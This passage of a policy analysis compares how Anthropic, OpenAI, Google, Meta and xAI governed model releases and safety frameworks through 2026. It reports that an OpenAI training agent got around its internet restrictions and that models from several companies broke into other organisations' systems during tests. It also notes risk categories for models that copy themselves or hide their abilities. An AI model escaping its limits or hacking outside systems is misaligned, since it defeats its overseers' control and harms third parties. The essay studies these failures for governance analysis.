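Tech Trenches doubts that the delay can be checked, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement in the prospectus would have carried legal risks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks six weeks is far too little. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.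 Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic may have lost more by holding back the Mythos model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The original 2023 version barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. OpenAI replaced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar.

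The change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The clause about rivals was the more important loosening. OpenAI said it would confirm that the danger had changed and announce its decision publicly before using the clause.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability, where its recent models had reached medium risk, and added risk categories, including models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI described the new requirements as stronger in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the structure more sensible but concluded that the framework "isn't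 much of a commitment" because it does not specify how reliable the safeguards must be.

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down" version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models OpenAI releases to others, whereas the older one also covers models the company uses internally. The new framework also says OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for input, while the older one commits the company to working with them. OpenAI could face penalties for violating the weaker framework. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

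Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and Calvin objects that it contains no binding rules on internal use of models. Both companies have therefore put their more demanding promises where the state will find them harder to enforce. The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which would do little to deter Marlow from skipping tests that cost $300 million in sales.

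### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models with critical abilities. The company was supposed to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might already have critical hacking abilities, but it had still not added the safeguards. It paused some training and testing, announced new precautions such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption, and promised to update the framework.

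OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra in early September. Not For Private Gain points out that the company improvised its precautions when it should have followed rules written in advance. The limit made OpenAI stop, but there was no agreed standard for when it could start again.

In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. On 28 September, the company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour.

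Giving up this launch is probably the best example of commercial restraint among OpenAI's known decisions in 2026. The researchers had no formal vote, but they could show managers what the model did in tests, and perhaps resign if nobody listened. OpenAI also had strong outside reasons to be careful. It had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, and California's attorney general was investigating it.

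### Google, Meta and xAI

The founders of Google and Meta control them through shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also controls his company. None of the three companies is known to give employees, trustees or a nonprofit any power over model releases. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but not on AI models.

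Google published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and that month it joined other developers in promising governments that they would be open about how they handled severe risks. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. Sixty British members of parliament later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. In 2025, Google also warned in the framework that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

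According to KTVU, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins after its own review.

Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk until it could reduce that risk. In August 2026, the company admitted that one of its Muse models had reached the internet during a security test and hacked another company. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down. He has enough votes to maintain or end such a delay even if other shareholders object.

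xAI has the weakest record of the three. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. In July 2025, it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, and supplied one the following month.

Around the end of 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI first limited image requests on X to paying users, then on 14 January 2026 blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. California's attorney general announced an investigation that same day. Britain's media regulator had opened one two days earlier, and Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok. Government pressure is the obvious explanation for xAI's change of policy.

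### Independent ratings

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal just by adopting one another's practices.

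Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, a nonprofit that also published ratings in July 2025. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, is broader. For its December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including conduct as well as policies, with an A worth 4.0.

| Company | Who controls the board | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
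|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | 35% | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 33% | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | Founders of its parent company | 20% | C (2.08) |
| Meta | Founder | 22% | D (1.10) |
| xAI | Founder | 18% | D (1.17) |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with stakeholder bodies, lead both lists, but the ratings are a poor test of those bodies. Both sets of ratings include credit for governance, so the two companies may score higher partly for having these bodies, whether or not the bodies have any effect. Stelling and colleagues, for example, gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated risk officer, while the median company scored zero. They also assessed what companies had written down, not whether they did it. Both sets of ratings were made before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

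Stelling and colleagues found that several developers judge their own risks partly by comparison with their competitors', and warned that standards across the industry could fall as a result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all had clauses allowing such comparisons. If one of them released a poorly protected model, the other two could cite it as a reason to relax their own limits, no matter who elected their directors.

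### Was it the structure?

Five companies are too few to settle the question. If structure made no difference and every ranking were equally likely, Anthropic and OpenAI would still take the top two places one time in ten. The two lists are also based on many of the same policies, so one does not independently confirm the other.

Founders who worry about AI are more likely to create a trust and to delay a risky model. Anthropic's founders designed its trust and hired people who shared their concerns, so they might have restricted Mythos even without trustees. Differences between Anthropic and xAI may therefore reflect their founders as much as their governance structures.

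Following one company over time avoids part of this problem, and the results do not suggest that the structures helped. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when its nonprofit still had full control and investors' profits were capped. Its most visible pauses came in 2026, after the nonprofit had given up some of its power. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its trust was already electing directors. However, the models had become much more dangerous by 2026, which could explain the pauses and hide any effect of the structures.

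The evidence for individual decisions is also thin.

| Decision | Known reasons | Public evidence that a stakeholder body changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Competition, unclear tests, slow government | None; directors elected by the trust voted for it |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June 2026 | The model's hacking ability | One outside expert's opinion |
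| Anthropic pauses cyber evaluations and some training, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Protection against theft; better alignment | None |
| OpenAI loosens its framework, April 2025 | OpenAI wanted clearer priorities and rules | None |
| OpenAI delays two models, before May 2026 | Not public | Yes, the safety committee's chair testified that it asked for both delays |
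| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Astra's abilities; agents escaping their limits | None; the committee's part is not public |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour; researchers' concerns | None for the committee; staff had informal influence |
| Meta delays a Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Meta has no such body |
| xAI restricts Grok's images, January 2026 | Investigations and bans | xAI has no such body |

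Direct evidence exists only for the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested, and nobody at the company resisted those. Trustees and directors may still have had an effect in other cases, because boards usually work in private, and a chief executive who expects the trustees to object may drop a plan before anyone writes it down.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, even though the companies have very different governance structures. Neither a trust nor a nonprofit prevented the failure. Public criticism may explain some of the caution that followed. Nolan notes that Anthropic announced its November delay while facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company into several of its costly decisions, sometimes in ways the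 public could not see.

Better records would make it possible to tell these causes apart. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when its safety committee delayed a model, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and how many staff the committee has. Anthropic could publish similar details about its trustees, including any of their requests that management refused.
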